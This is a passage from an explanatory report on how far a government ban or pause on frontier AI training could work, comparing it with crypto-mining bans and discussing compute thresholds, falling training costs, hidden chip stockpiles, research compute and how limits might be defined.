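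These gaps probably understate how far behind the followers are, because Raschka compares models by public release date and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Catching up is easier than taking the lead because followers can study the leaders' published methods and models' answers, so followers might slow down if the leaders stopped. They would also need chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

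AI companies have also asked for limits, which miners had no reason to do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan offered to work on shared measures. Their companies would presumably find it easier to stop if their rivals did too. Likewise, a state that fears a rival's AI has a reason to accept a joint halt even if it would never stop alone.

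Foreign rivals could matter more than anything officials do at home if a ban lasts for years, but they matter little when an order halts one training run for a few weeks to fix a specific danger.

### When a model takes less computing to train

Kaplan argues that most of the recent growth in AI capabilities has come from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get better results from the same amount of computation. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations on a single training run, the threshold at which California's and New York's AI safety laws begin to apply. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a lower threshold of 10²⁵.

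The table shows what would happen if the computation needed to match a given model fell by two-thirds each year. That rate is only an assumption. Each training run lasts 90 days and uses H100s at half their peak speed.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 12,900 | 17 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 | 5.6 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 | 1.9 MW |
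| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 480 | 0.6 MW |

After one year, the site would use less than the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellites can reliably detect data centres. After three years, it would use about as much power as seven average Malaysian mines.

A ban on frontier AI training would become less effective over time in a way that mining bans did not. A hidden mining machine usually earns fewer coins each year because newer machines elsewhere raise the difficulty of mining. But a hidden stock of AI chips can train better models each year as training methods improve, even if its owner adds no chips.

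backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls Kaplan's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing. The post points out that the figure covers later training stages as well as pretraining. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the claim is about most of Anthropic's 2026 models, not all of them, and that the largest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. A ban at that level might therefore still stop some of the most capable models.

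The figure also leaves out the research behind each run. Developers use large amounts of computing to test ideas and generate training data, and Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

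Labor includes work done by AI systems. If a government cut research computing by 90% and labor stayed the same, progress would fall to 0.1^0.45, or 35% of its earlier rate. The real fall could be larger, since AI systems that do research need computing too. The independent evaluator METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. After counting the growth in research computing, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half and concludes that limits on research computing would be more effective than METR's figure implies.

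A secret site with 12,900 chips could perhaps repeat a known method, but it would have little capacity left to discover new ones. It would depend on other people's published or leaked research. A government could slow the fall in compute requirements by limiting research at the large, known sites, and Scher and colleagues would also restrict certain kinds of AI research by law. Such a law would be harder to enforce than a power cutoff, because researchers can work on ideas without using a noticeable amount of electricity.

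A long ban must also define what it forbids. Mining is easy to define, because a Bitcoin machine either computes hashes or does nothing. For AI, Pachocki suggested limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results. In an example from Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3, but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index against o3's 149. A limit based only on pretraining could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

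Officials can avoid this problem for a single run by naming the job that has to stop. But a ban lasting years needs a limit that developers cannot easily get around, and officials would have to keep lowering any compute limit as training methods improved.
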